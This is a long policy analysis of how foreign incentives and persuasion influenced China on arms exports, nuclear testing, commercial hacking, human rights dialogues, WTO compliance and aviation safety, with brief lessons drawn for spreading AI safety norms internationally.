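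## Talks with and without incentives: arms exports, cyber theft and human rights

Governments sometimes understand a safety practice and still reject it because they would lose money, military strength or power at home. A foreign government can then try conditionality, tying a reward or penalty to the change it wants. The United States did this to China over arms exports from 1987 and over commercial hacking from 2014. The European Union has discussed human rights with China since 1995, but with very little to offer or withhold. The results differ a great deal. The subjects do too, so it is hard to isolate the effect of incentives. Four small European countries provide a fairer test, because foreign organisations there tried persuasion alone on some laws and added incentives on others.

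### Persuasion and membership in eastern Europe

In the 1990s Latvia, Estonia, Slovakia and Romania all hoped to join the EU. Each had a large minority, and many politicians in each country did not want to extend that minority's rights. In Latvia, for example, about 700,000 Russian speakers became stateless when the country declared independence. The EU, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) and the Council of Europe, which promotes human rights, pressed the four governments to pass fairer laws.

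In *International Actors on the Domestic Scene* (2004), the political scientist Judith Kelley divided this history into 64 cases, each covering one issue under one government. She interviewed 76 people and recorded whether the resulting law met international standards. In some cases, the organisations relied on visits, letters, praise and public criticism. In others, the EU or the Council of Europe also said explicitly that membership depended on the change. Kelley found a large difference in outcomes between the two groups.

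| What the organisations did | Cases | Law met the standards | Law partly met them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Persuasion only | 25 | 2 | 5 |
| Persuasion and a membership condition | 19 | 14 | 2 |

These counts slightly understate how well persuasion worked, because the organisations got involved more often where domestic opposition was strong. Kelley therefore estimated the chance of a satisfactory law at different levels of opposition. Where opposition was weak, persuasion alone raised that chance from 24 to 74 percent, though the higher figure rests on five or fewer cases. Where opposition was strong, persuasion alone had a 3 percent chance of success, and adding a membership condition raised this to 57 percent.

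The individual cases show why. When Max van der Stoel, the OSCE's commissioner for national minorities, warned Slovakia about a draft election law, the foreign minister replied that parliament had already passed it. Some politicians were polite to van der Stoel in meetings and mocked his suggestions after he left. For years Latvia and Estonia ignored the OSCE's advice to let stateless children become citizens, but both passed the necessary laws once the EU backed the advice. One Estonian member of parliament told Kelley that she had changed her vote because of the link to EU membership. Some of her colleagues said in their speeches that they were giving in to international pressure. The link gave them a reason to vote for the law and an excuse to give their voters, even though they hadn't changed their minds about citizenship.

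Persuasion still helped, because the EU usually insisted that a government solve a problem without specifying how, and the OSCE's advisers often supplied the content of the new law. The organisations never set a condition without also trying to persuade, so Kelley's cases can't show how well a condition alone would have worked. She also measured mainly the content of the laws, which officials may have applied badly. But in several cases a government ignored advice for years and gave way only when membership depended on it, which is hard to explain without the incentive.

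### No club for China to join

The EU could offer these countries membership, which was worth far more to their governments than the support they would lose by passing the laws it asked for. In an invented example, a citizenship law costs a government the equivalent of $1 billion in lost support, and EU membership would be worth $50 billion to it. Membership is years away and may never come, so the government counts only a fifth of its value, but that is still $10 billion, ten times the cost of the law.

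Nobody can offer China a comparable reward for adopting a safety practice. Entry to the World Trade Organization came closest, but foreign governments could offer it only once. Penalties are also harder to use on a great power, because it can retaliate and the country imposing them loses business too. The leaders of a great power may also find it humiliating to be told to adopt a club's rules, which a small country expects to do when it applies to join.

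So Washington had only smaller rewards and penalties to work with. China's arms exports are the best evidence of what these can achieve.

### Reactors and missiles for Iran

China denounced the main arms control treaties for years before it began to sign them. Hecker notes that it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 9 March 1992, more than twenty years after the treaty took effect. Gill and Medeiros (2000), in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, connect this with Beijing's campaign to repair its image after the army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. France joined the treaty the same year as China, which would otherwise have been the only recognised nuclear-weapon state outside it.

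After joining the treaty, China could still sell peaceful nuclear technology to Iran, because the treaty allows such trade with countries that accept international inspections, as Iran had. But the United States suspected Iran of a secret weapons programme and wanted China to stop. Its main leverage was a 1985 agreement that would let American companies sell nuclear technology to China. The agreement had never been implemented, and President Bill Clinton could activate it only by certifying that China was not helping other countries build nuclear weapons.

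China made a series of concessions in 1996 and 1997. In May 1996, after the United States threatened sanctions over a Chinese sale of ring magnets to an uninspected nuclear facility in Pakistan, China promised not to assist any such facility again. In September 1997 it published rules on nuclear exports, and in October it joined the Zangger Committee, a group of countries that coordinates such rules. At a summit later that month, it promised in writing not to start any new nuclear cooperation with Iran. China gave up the sale of two power reactors to Iran and cancelled a plant there that would have made uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in enrichment.

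Officials in Beijing told Gill and Medeiros that Chinese leaders dropped the Iranian deals mainly to improve relations with the United States. They said China's nuclear industry had not pushed hard for the nuclear agreement, because it could already get technology from Russia, France and Canada. If they were right, the prospect of a successful summit persuaded the leaders more than the agreement did.

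American pressure worked less well on missiles. In October 1987 the Reagan administration paused its relaxation of controls on technology exports to China because Iran had obtained Chinese Silkworm anti-ship missiles. In March 1988 China privately promised to end these missile exports, and Washington ended the pause. China then helped Iran build its own version of the missile.

Something similar happened with ballistic missiles. In 1991 and 1992 China promised to follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among supplier countries, in return for the US lifting sanctions. It apparently never delivered the complete M-9 and M-11 missiles it had discussed selling to Iran. But the guidelines did not cover short-range missiles, and China said much of its help to Iran was for a missile with a range of only 180 kilometres. China had also not accepted the annex listing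 the controlled components. Chinese companies reportedly kept selling gyroscopes, machine tools and test equipment, some of which could help Iran build longer-range missiles.

In September 1997 the Chinese foreign minister gave his American counterpart a private, spoken promise to stop selling Iran two types of anti-ship missile. The CIA reported the following year that China had apparently kept it. But in 1999 a newspaper cited leaked American intelligence about a Chinese contract to upgrade a different Iranian missile. The talks had produced a pledge, level 4 on the five-level scale, but the two governments may never have agreed on which missiles it covered, which would mean they lacked the shared terms of level 2.

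Both cases involved the same government and the same customer, so the difference probably lies in the exports. Missile sales mattered more to the manufacturers. In the 1980s, three Chinese research academies that were short of money designed missiles specifically to sell abroad, and in 1997 some manufacturers opposed the ban on cruise missile sales to Iran because it cost them revenue. The nuclear pledges were also easier to check, because China had promised to cancel particular construction projects, and a half-built reactor is much harder to hide than a crate of missile gyroscopes.

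A sincere promise from China's leaders was not enough, because the Chinese government did not always know what its own exporters were doing. In the late 1980s the Foreign Ministry's American department had a draft of the missile guidelines but did not know that another part of the ministry was negotiating a sale to Saudi Arabia that would violate them. Economic reform later created thousands of small trading companies, and the government lacked the staff to inform all of them of its export rules.

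The most durable result of the American pressure may therefore have been administrative. The Foreign Ministry created an arms control department in 1997, while most of the Chinese government was shrinking. Its diplomats gained little from arms sales and had to handle the foreign complaints, so they had reason to argue for restraint. In 2002 China published export rules for missile technology, which partly closed the gap that its companies had used.

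### Signing the test ban

China gave up more when it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. The United States had conducted over a thousand nuclear tests and China only 45, so a ban would preserve the American lead. China's weapons scientists said they were "not technically ready". The Foreign Ministry replied that China's reputation as a responsible great power was at stake, and the leadership sided with the ministry.

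The pressure came from many countries. After France finished its last series of tests in January 1996, China was the only country still testing. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, which lie near the Chinese test site, formally protested. China had long presented itself as a champion of disarmament and of the developing world, and almost every developing country wanted the treaty. When China announced the end of its tests, it said it was partly responding to appeals from countries without nuclear weapons.

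China also faced some material pressure. Japan froze its grants to China in 1995 in protest at China's nuclear tests, and some analysts think China cancelled a test that autumn to avoid losing more aid. But most Japanese aid came as cheap loans, which Japan did not freeze, and China tested twice more in 1996.

The military also got more tests before it lost the argument. China carried out six between June 1994 and July 1996, more than double its usual rate. In June 1996 it announced that it would test only once more, and soon afterwards it dropped its main objections to the treaty. In 1999 the government said that Chinese scientists had mastered small warheads as early as the 1970s and 1980s. If that is true, China gave up less by signing than outsiders thought. International opinion probably persuaded China to sign, but it did so when a test ban would do its weapons programme the least harm.

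### Pressure or status?

Scholars disagree about what this record shows. Medeiros argues in *Reluctant Restraint* that American diplomacy played a significant and lasting part in China's gradual support for nonproliferation. The export cases fit this view well, because Chinese promises often followed American threats or offers.

In *Social States*, the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston focuses on what happened to Chinese diplomats inside international institutions between 1980 and 2000. He looks for cases in which China cooperated against its material interests, and he tests three explanations. The first is mimicking, in which newcomers copy others because they don't yet know how to behave. The second is social influence, in which a government conforms to win praise or avoid shame, without changing its mind. The third is persuasion, in which it does change its mind. China was a relative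 newcomer to these institutions, which made such effects easier to look for. The forums Johnston studied included the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva and the test-ban talks.

Gill and Medeiros also describe a smaller case of social influence. In August 1995 the ASEAN Regional Forum, a group of governments that discusses security in Asia, encouraged its members to publish statements of their defence policies. China issued its first white paper on arms control three months later. Foreign governments welcomed it more warmly than Chinese officials had expected, and many Chinese diplomats then called for a fuller one. The second came out in July 1998, in time for the forum's next meeting. Nobody had offered China a reward or threatened it, but neither paper contained much that Beijing had not already published, so this is evidence that the wish for approval can produce a concession that gives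 up little.

Medeiros and Johnston disagree less than it first appears. Medeiros credits American diplomacy with helping China to recognise the dangers of proliferation, which is partly persuasion. In 1996, for example, American officials tried to persuade China that it had its own reasons not to arm Iran with missiles that could threaten shipping, because it would need more and more oil from the Persian Gulf. A summit in Washington also offers both material benefits and status, so historians cannot cleanly separate the two.

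It is also hard to tell whether Chinese leaders were persuaded or merely conformed. According to Gill and Medeiros, the leaders justified the test ban as serving China's national interest and showed little sign of a more cooperative view of security. I think American incentives explain most of the change in exports, and concern for status explains most of the decision on testing. The distinction matters for talks between two governments because social influence depends on an audience. Nearly the whole world was watching what China did about nuclear tests, whereas a private meeting about missile parts involved only one other government.

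### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the hacking of trade secrets to help its own companies. The promise did not cover spying for national security. The United States had long distinguished between the two kinds of spying, and by accepting that distinction Beijing publicly acknowledged a problem it had rarely discussed.

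Before Xi's visit, Washington had put pressure on China with criminal charges and the threat of sanctions. In May 2014 it charged five Chinese army officers with commercial hacking, the first such charges against employees of a foreign government. In April 2015 Obama signed an order allowing the government to freeze the property of foreign hackers. Late that summer, newspapers reported that his administration was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies and individuals. A week before the visit, Obama told American business leaders that he was planning measures to show that the United States was more than "mildly upset".

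The best data on what happened next come from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye. It covers 72 groups that FireEye suspected of operating from China or serving Chinese interests, and 262 successful break-ins, 182 of them in the United States. FireEye counted more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

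But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, so the pledge can't have started it and may have done little more than confirm it. FireEye saw a further drop just before Xi's visit, perhaps because Beijing wanted to avoid embarrassment during the trip.

The timing of the decline fits the American charges of May 2014. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reports that some members of the Obama administration saw the decline as proof that their approach had worked. But the timing also fits changes inside China. Xi took personal charge of internet security policy in February 2014, began to centralise the army's hacking units, and cracked down on officials who used state resources for private gain. The crackdown would have given hackers who stole designs on the side for local companies good reason to stop. FireEye partly credited all of these causes,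 along with the public exposure of Chinese hacking since 2013. NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in the US* reports that FireEye executive Kevin Mandia also mentioned the threat of sanctions just before the agreement.

I think American pressure probably contributed, because Xi's reforms explain why China's hackers became more disciplined but not why he would want them to leave American companies alone. Nobody knows how much it contributed.

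The fall in intrusions may have been smaller than it looked. One sceptic told The Christian Science Monitor that the sample was small. FireEye also mainly saw intrusions against its own customers, and it would have missed hackers who learned to hide better. One group replaced many of its tools after a report exposed them. Thirteen groups were still breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the pledge.

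One of these groups collected files on navigation software from an American technology company. Both an air force and a manufacturer could use such software, so outsiders could not tell whether the theft broke the agreement. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, called the pledge short-lived and unenforceable in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026. He pointed out that it banned only theft intended to help companies, and that neither country trusts the other to judge intent.

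By 2018 American officials were openly saying that China had gone back to commercial hacking. That December the Justice Department charged two Chinese hackers with a global campaign against technology companies and accused China of breaking its commitment. FireEye's monthly count ended in May 2016, so it is hard to tell how close the hacking came to its earlier level. By the time of the charges the two countries were in a trade war, and Beijing had less reason to keep a promise it had made partly to protect the relationship.

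### Forty rounds on human rights

The EU and China have held a regular human rights dialogue since 1995. In its early years the Europeans could threaten to sponsor a resolution criticising China at the UN Commission on Human Rights. China suspended the dialogue over one such resolution in 1996. The talks resumed after European governments failed to agree on another the following year, and in 1998 the EU decided not to sponsor one. In 1997 and 1998 China signed the two main UN human rights treaties. It has ratified the one on economic and social rights but not the one on civil and political rights. The threat of a resolution, though small, may have helped to win the signatures, and the Europeans gave it up partly to keep the talks going.

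The fullest study is Kinzelbach's *The EU's Human Rights Dialogue with China* (2015), which draws on classified EU documents and interviews with diplomats and officials. According to Human Rights Watch's *Underestimating Bad Faith* (2014), Kinzelbach provides ample evidence that quiet diplomacy did little to improve human rights in China. The political scientist Andrew Nathan, in a comment on the book, calls the dialogue a "fig leaf" for the EU's lack of more effective policies.

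The Ludwig Boltzmann Institute's *Human Rights Dialogues as Instruments of EU Foreign Policy* summarises an earlier study in which Kinzelbach explained the failure with the spiral model. According to this model, a repressive government first denies that the norm applies to it, then makes tactical concessions, and only later accepts the norm and begins to follow it. Persuasion works in the later stages, when officials have to defend their conduct by the norm's own standards. Kinzelbach concluded that China had not reached those stages, and recommended that the EU bring back an element of conditionality by putting China's reputation at risk.

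The fortieth round took place in Brussels on 13 June 2025. The official EU account, *40th Human Rights Dialogue with the European Union takes place in Brussels* (EEAS, 2025), lists about twenty people whose cases the EU raised. They included Gui Minhai, a Swedish bookseller serving ten years in prison, and Ilham Tohti, a Uyghur scholar serving a life sentence. The EU had raised both cases for years. Human Rights Watch (2025), which put the dialogue's achievements "closer to zero" than to forty, reported that the EU had not obtained Gui's release or even a sign that Tohti was alive.

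Defenders of such dialogues can reply that they should be judged against what would have happened without them. Repression in China has grown worse under Xi, but a prisoner whom foreign diplomats ask about every year may still be treated better than one whom nobody mentions. The EU does ask China, for example, to allow prisoners contact with their families, and outsiders would rarely learn whether such a request had helped. The meetings also cost very little.

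Some governments believe that their own dialogues with China have brought some improvement. Human Rights Watch reports that these governments agree the dialogue must not be the only occasion on which they raise human rights. Critics' main objection to the EU's dialogue is that it confines the subject to a private meeting of lower-level officials, which they argue makes it easier for Beijing to keep human rights out of summits and trade talks. Domino Theory's *Lost Leverage* reports that, before the dialogue's thirty-ninth round, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the World Uyghur Congress called for the EU to suspend it.

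I find the critics more convincing, though the case against the dialogue depends on whether European leaders would say more elsewhere if it ended. If they would not, ending it would only remove the annual list of names.

China has been willing to keep talking. In October 2026 it held the nineteenth round of a similar dialogue with Switzerland, at which Swiss diplomats raised the treatment of Tibetans and Uyghurs (Webindia123, *Tibet, Uyghur rights concerns raised in Geneva with China*, 2026). Ten days earlier, its mission to the EU had told the European Parliament to stop interfering in China's internal affairs (Global Times, *Chinese Mission to EU firmly opposes European Parliament report*, 2026). A government can apparently attend talks about a norm for thirty years while rejecting the other side's right to raise it.

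### What Beijing had to give up

What Chinese leaders stood to lose explains the successes and failures better than incentives alone. China stopped nuclear testing without a large reward, and it went on helping Iran with missiles despite American sanctions. Chinese leaders gave up little by cancelling two reactors for Iran. But freeing political prisoners and allowing open criticism could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, and no foreign government could compensate them for that. Kelley similarly found that persuasion alone worked mainly where domestic opposition was weak.

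It also mattered whether anyone powerful in Beijing wanted the change. The Foreign Ministry argued for the test ban and had its own reasons to dislike missile sales. Foreign pressure gave it a better argument against the army and the arms companies. European diplomats had no comparable ally on human rights, because the ministry that received their complaints had nothing to gain from challenging the police and no power over them.

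The promises China kept best were specific, and outsiders could check them. Seismometers can detect a nuclear test, and satellites can photograph a reactor. The missile and hacking pledges depended on technical definitions or on intent, which left room for violations that nobody could prove.

Even a successful bargain may last only as long as the relationship that produced it. A Chinese official told Gill and Medeiros in 1997 that Beijing had kept the option of resuming nuclear exports to Iran. A practice is more likely to survive a later dispute if the rival has written it into its own regulations and assigned officials to enforce it.

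Limits on releasing model weights are probably the hardest AI safety norm to spread by persuasion alone, because Chinese companies would lose so much by accepting them. Washington would probably have to offer something valuable in return, and the most obvious option, access to advanced chips, would also strengthen its rival.

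## Trade as a carrier of norms: what was expected of China's entry into the WTO

In 1993 President Clinton made China's normal access to the American market conditional on progress on human rights, but he dropped the condition a year later. A contributor to *Did America Get China Wrong?* (2018) who had to carry out the policy blames this on infighting in Washington, which arose because the condition set one American interest against another. By 2000 Clinton was arguing that trade itself would push China towards political change.

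China began negotiating in 1986 to join what became the World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets trade rules for its members and settles their disputes. It became a member in December 2001. Other governments asked it for lower tariffs and open markets, but not for elections or a free press. China's later record therefore helps show whether trade spreads political norms when no one makes them a condition.

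### What Clinton predicted

Clinton (2000), in *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies*, asked Congress to make China's normal trading status permanent. He expected foreign competition to close inefficient state companies and private ones to replace them. Workers would no longer depend on the government for jobs, housing, clinics and schools, so the Communist Party would have fewer ways to control them. Cheaper phones and computers would bring them more information. People who had grown used to making their own economic choices would "demand a greater say".

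The WTO's judges were expected to get the Chinese government used to following rules it had not written. Roth (2000), a State Department official, added in *A Strategy for the Future* that China would come to depend more on the rule of law and the free flow of information.

Clinton said WTO membership could not guarantee political reform and that other countries had to keep up their pressure on human rights. But he also said that economic innovation and political empowerment "will inevitably go hand in hand", and he joked that censoring the internet was like "trying to nail Jell-O to the wall".

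Political freedom was the last in a series of expected steps, so it could easily fail to happen even if each step looked likely. If each of five steps had an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the last would happen only about a third of the time.

Clinton's predictions can be checked one by one. The best-known ratings of political freedom come from Freedom House, an American organisation that scores political rights and civil liberties around the world.

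| Prediction in March 2000 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Chinese tariffs will fall by half or more within five years | The average tariff fell from about 15 percent in 2001 to about 10 percent by 2007 and 7.5 percent in 2020 |
| American companies will not have to hand over technology to sell in China | The United States brought a WTO complaint about this in 2018 and still listed it as a problem in 2026 |
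| An international body will make binding rulings on Chinese decisions | Other members had brought 47 complaints by October 2021, and China changed most of the measures it lost over |
| The state will no longer be everyone's employer | By 2018 private companies provided more than 80 percent of urban jobs, according to official figures |
| China will fail to control the internet | More than a billion people in China are online, under one of the world's strictest censorship systems |
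| People will demand a greater say, and liberty will spread | Freedom House gave China its worst possible rating for political rights in 2001. China's overall score fell from 15 out of 100 in 2017 to 9 in 2025 |

Most of the expected intermediate steps happened. Income per person also rose, from about $1,000 in 2001 to about $13,000 in 2024. But the Party found ways to stay in control. It built the censorship system that Clinton had thought impossible, and in 2002 it formally opened its membership to business owners, who might otherwise have organised against it. The political scientist Aaron Friedberg believes Washington underestimated the Party's "resilience, resourcefulness, and ruthlessness" (quoted in *Engagement With China Has Not Failed*, The National Interest).

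### Where China followed the rules

A WTO dispute begins when one government complains about a specific measure another has taken. If talks fail, a panel of trade experts rules on the measure, and the loser can appeal. If a government ignores a final ruling against it, the winner may retaliate by raising tariffs on its goods.

The first WTO case China lost was about car parts. The European Union, the United States and Canada complained because China charged 25 percent on parts imported as kits for a complete car, although its tariff on parts was 10 percent. The ruling against China took effect in January 2009, and China repealed the charge by the end of August, according to *China's Response to WTO Complaints Filed Against It* (Lester and Zhu, 2018).

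The 47 complaints brought against China by October 2021 covered 34 separate matters. China had settled 15 of these and carried out rulings in 12 more, with one major failure over imported films. Six were still in progress and one had lapsed. Bacchus, Lester and Zhu (2018) concluded that China does a "reasonably good job" of complying, and that the United States should therefore bring more cases.

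China also changed many rules without a lawsuit. By its own count, the central government reviewed about 2,300 laws and regulations after China joined the WTO, and local governments reviewed about 190,000. China Services Info's *China and the World Trade Organization*, which gives the Chinese government's view, describes national campaigns to teach people the WTO's rules.

The dispute over films was part of a larger one about who could import books, music and films into China. The government had let only state companies import them, partly because that made censorship easier. After losing the case, it let other companies import books and recordings. It kept the state monopoly on importing films but agreed to let in more American ones. Censors continued to check the content of all these imports, because the WTO had ruled only on who could import them.

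### Slow and narrow compliance

In *Paper Compliance*, Webster (2013) accepts that China has a strong formal record of implementing WTO rulings but argues that changing a law does not guarantee compliance. China usually made the changes a ruling required and no more, as other members do.

A government that loses a case can also benefit from delay, because the WTO does not make it repay what it collected in the meantime. The car parts case took about three and a half years. A carmaker importing $100 million of kits a year would have paid $15 million a year above the normal tariff, or more than $50 million by the end of the case. The extra charge would have given it a reason to buy Chinese parts instead. China also put extra duties on American chicken in 2010, lost a case about them in 2013, and lifted them only in 2018.

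A government can also bring back an old policy in a new form. After losing a WTO case over rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, China removed its export quotas and duties on them in 2015. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, this time citing national security, for which WTO rules make an exception.

The rules only partly restrained China's subsidies. China abolished several kinds after complaints, including rewards for exporting "famous brands" and support for makers of wind turbines that used Chinese components. But *Red Ink* (DiPippo, Mazzocco and Kennedy, 2022) estimated that China still spent at least 1.7 percent of its national income on industrial policy in 2019, against about 0.4 percent in the United States. The Office of the United States Trade Representative's *2025 Report to Congress on China's WTO Compliance*,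 published in March 2026, still lists industrial subsidies, state-owned companies and excess factory capacity among the American complaints.

### Why commercial rules travelled further

A foreign carmaker can see on its customs bill that it paid 25 percent instead of 10, and it has a financial reason to complain to its government. But it is hard to tell when China has broken a promise to move towards a market economy, as it was with the missile pledges.

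China's leaders also wanted many of the changes. President Jiang Zemin and the prime minister, Zhu Rongji, used WTO membership to push economic reforms at home. China had already cut its average tariff from its early-1990s level of more than 40 percent, partly to qualify for membership. It would probably have opened its markets further even outside the WTO, but more slowly and with less reason to continue when an industry objected.

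WTO rules covered tariffs but not political rights. Political rights also threatened the Party's hold on power, while tariff cuts did not, so comparing the two can't show how much difference enforcement made.

The tariff and import rules became a verified obligation, the highest level on the five-level scale. That obligation has since weakened, and China is not the only country responsible. The United States blocked the appointment of new judges to the WTO's appeals court, so the court has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A government that loses a case can now stall it by appealing, unless it has agreed to use a substitute system that China and some other members set up.

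The shared language has survived better. *China's Rise, the U.S., and the WTO* notes that China defends its policies by arguing about what WTO law requires, without rejecting the law itself. China has also published annual reports on American violations since 2023, according to its commerce ministry, MOFCOM (2025). The two governments accuse each other of breaking the same rules, so they at least agree on what the rules are.

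### Did engagement fail?

In January 2018 the US trade representative said that the United States "erred in supporting China's entry into the WTO". Later that year Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner, who both went on to become senior officials under President Joe Biden, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that "diplomatic and commercial engagement have not brought political and economic openness" to China. Cato Unbound's *Perhaps No One Lost China* (2018) quotes both statements to show how much opinion in Washington had changed.

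The journalist James Mann had foreseen the problem more than a decade earlier. Axios' *Jim Mann details why "engagement" with China failed* (2018) quotes him asking what would happen if China became rich and fully part of the world economy but remained "entirely undemocratic".

Johnston (2019), in *The Failures of the 'Failure of Engagement' with China*, replies that political liberalisation was seldom the main aim of engagement. Samuel Berger, Clinton's national security adviser, said in 2000 that bringing China into the WTO was "not, by itself, a human rights policy". Chas Freeman, who worked on China from the Nixon to the Clinton administrations, recalled that the United States aimed almost entirely to change how China behaved abroad. One of Obama's senior advisers said the president's goals for East Asia did not include changing China's political system.

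Johnston then judges the policy by the goals Clinton set for it in 1997. Clinton said engagement would draw China into international arrangements in six areas: security partnerships, open trade, arms control, cooperation against terrorism and crime, the environment, and human rights. Johnston finds that China arguably became more supportive of these arrangements in every area except human rights, where he sees no improvement in political and civil liberties and considerable regression under Xi Jinping.

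He also credits engagement with making Chinese society more liberal, though not the government. In opinion surveys, young educated city dwellers, people who have been abroad and employees of joint ventures with foreign companies tend to hold more liberal and less nationalistic views than other Chinese. But people who already hold liberal views may be more likely to travel or to seek a job in a foreign company, which weakens this evidence.

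Johnston is right that officials hedged, but he gives too little weight to the times they did not. He quotes Clinton, who in early 1997 compared the growth of liberty in China to the fall of the Berlin Wall and added, "I just think it's inevitable". Johnston reads this as predicting that the public would put pressure on the government, more than that China would become a democracy. But an ordinary listener would probably have expected the pressure to work, as it had in Berlin.

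Public statements are an unreliable guide to what officials expected. In 2000 the Clinton administration needed the votes of members of Congress who cared about human rights, so it had reason to exaggerate how much trade would help. After China became more repressive, officials had reason to say they had never expected much. The result also matters more than their intentions in judging whether trade spreads political norms. China traded with democracies on an enormous scale for two decades and did not become politically freer.

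The critics still have to show that another policy would have worked better. Johnston suggests that a China shut out of world markets might have armed faster and helped Iran and North Korea build nuclear weapons. This is as speculative as the critics' belief that the United States would have contained China earlier and more successfully. A less connected China would probably have been poorer, so it might have been more hostile but less able to act on it.

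The vote Clinton asked for in 2000 decided less than the later argument implies. As he told his audience, Congress could not decide whether China would join the WTO, only whether American exporters would share in the benefits. A refusal would have damaged relations with China and kept the yearly risk of Congress raising tariffs on Chinese goods. That risk would have discouraged some American companies from moving production to China, but it is hard to see how a refusal would have made China more democratic.

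### Does trade make countries democratic?

Research on many countries might show whether China was an exception. Countries that trade more tend to be more democratic, but this could be because democracies open their markets. *Why the Move to Free Trade?* (Milner and Kubota, 2005) found that governments in developing countries tended to cut tariffs as they became more democratic between 1970 and 1999, which supports that explanation.

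López-Córdova and Meissner (2005), in *The Globalization of Trade and Democracy, 1870-2000*, used geography to get around this problem of reverse causation. A country's distance from its trading partners strongly affects how much it trades, and becoming more democratic does not change that distance. The two economists therefore estimated each country's trade from its geography and tested whether countries with more predicted trade were more democratic.

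Countries that traded more were more democratic, and the estimated effect after the Second World War was very large. An increase in trade of one standard deviation, roughly how far a typical country is from the average, could make a country like Indonesia or Venezuela as democratic as the United States or Britain. But the effect varied by region, and exporting more oil or other commodities did not seem to make countries more democratic.

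An effect that large should be treated with caution. A country close to rich democracies trades more with them, but it also receives more of their broadcasts, tourists and diplomatic pressure, and with this method the effects of all of these are attributed to trade. Other methods give different results. In *Economic Globalization and Democracy*, Li and Reuveny (2003) studied 127 countries from 1970 to 1996 and found that openness to trade reduced democracy.

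It is also doubtful that growing richer makes a country more democratic. Rich countries are more often democratic than poor ones, but *Income and Democracy* (Acemoglu et al., 2008) compared countries with their own past and found no evidence that rising income had this effect. Older differences between countries, such as how their early institutions developed, may have made some both rich and democratic.

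As a presidential candidate in 1999, George W. Bush cited Chile and Taiwan as places where economic freedom had led to democracy, but warned that there were "no guarantees". Both were much smaller than China and depended heavily on the United States. Studies comparing countries give some reason to hope that trade encourages democracy, but their findings conflict too much to justify confidence about any one country, especially one as large and tightly governed as China.

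### Why Chinese airlines became safe

Commercial contact has been much better at spreading safety practices, and Chinese civil aviation is a good example. Three crashes of Chinese airliners between July 1992 and June 1994 killed more than 400 people. After a crash that killed 44 people in August 2010, Chinese airlines flew for more than eleven years without another fatal airliner accident, until a crash in March 2022 killed 132.

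Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who studied the sharing of nuclear locks, calls China's safety record in aviation and nuclear power a "puzzling finding". He told AI2050, the research programme that supports his work, that the US Federal Aviation Administration held up China as a model when helping India improve its aviation safety. The finding is puzzling because safety experts usually expect dangerous industries to do worst in countries without a free press or independent groups that can expose violations.

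Foreign regulators had power over Chinese airlines. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether each country's regulator meets international standards, and airlines from a country that fails cannot add routes to the United States. India failed in January 2014 and did not regain its rating until April 2015. Chinese airlines also bought most of their large aircraft from Boeing and Airbus, which had good reason to teach their customers to fly and maintain the planes safely.

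Ding's early research suggests that industry associations also mattered. A crash by one airline makes passengers nervous about the others, so airlines in rich countries have an incentive to help the weakest. Nuclear power companies founded their own association, the World Association of Nuclear Operators, after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Companies in such industries share information about incidents and safety privately, and their peers can shame the worst performers. Ding thinks this works better than public shaming, because the operator of a badly run plant would hide its data if the public could see them. But the secrecy makes it hard for researchers to confirm that the pressure works.

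China used a different method from the United States to get aviation workers to report mistakes. American regulators protect pilots and technicians who report problems. Chinese workers feared punishment for reporting them, which was one of the main obstacles to safer flying. According to Ding's interviews, China solved this by punishing people more for failing to report. Foreigners who hope to spread a safety practice may therefore do better to insist on the result, such as complete reports, and let the other side decide how to achieve it.

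It is uncertain how much of the improvement came from foreign trade. The Chinese government owned the largest airlines, could order them to slow their growth, and had its own reasons to prevent crashes. New aircraft are also safer than old ones wherever they fly. But foreign standards, training and inspections gave Chinese regulators tested practices to adopt, and airlines that wanted to fly abroad had a reason to accept them.

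AI companies that want to sell abroad could face similar pressure, but only where a foreign customer or regulator checks for safety and can stop the sale. A European bank could ask a Chinese AI company for the results of independent safety tests before signing a contract. A programmer who downloads a free Chinese model signs no such contract and will rarely ask for test results.

Foreign demands will also do less for people in China if companies can meet them by changing only their exports. An airline uses many of the same pilots, mechanics and aircraft on domestic and foreign routes, so better maintenance protects both sets of passengers. A toy factory, however, can use safe paint on exports and cheaper paint on toys sold in China. AI safety includes practices of both types. If a company tests a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it anywhere, the results apply in every country,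 but it could put a filter against dangerous requests only on the version it sells abroad. Military systems, and models that a company keeps for its own use, have no foreign customers to make such demands.

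## Rules for dangerous encounters: naval agreements and hotlines

Rival navies that share the same waters have good reason to ask each other to sail carefully, although no foreign customer can make them do it. Both may fear an accident, such as a collision that one side takes for an attack. They can agree on how their crews should behave and whom to call when something goes wrong, even if they agree on nothing else. Each can see whether the other's ships keep their distance. The United States and the Soviet Union made such an agreement in 1972. The United States and China have made several since 1998, with much poorer results.

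### Collisions before 1972

In the 1950s most clashes happened in the air. More than a hundred American airmen died on intelligence flights along, and sometimes across, the Soviet border. In the 1960s the Soviet navy grew from a coastal force into an ocean-going fleet, and the danger moved to the sea. Soviet spy ships harassed American aircraft carriers, and warships of both navies deliberately bumped each other. The American destroyer *Walker* collided with a Soviet destroyer in the Sea of Japan on 10 May 1967, according to the Australian Naval Institute's *The 1967 Walker–Besslednyi Collision*. A year later a Soviet bomber that had been making close passes by the carrier *Essex* crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew.

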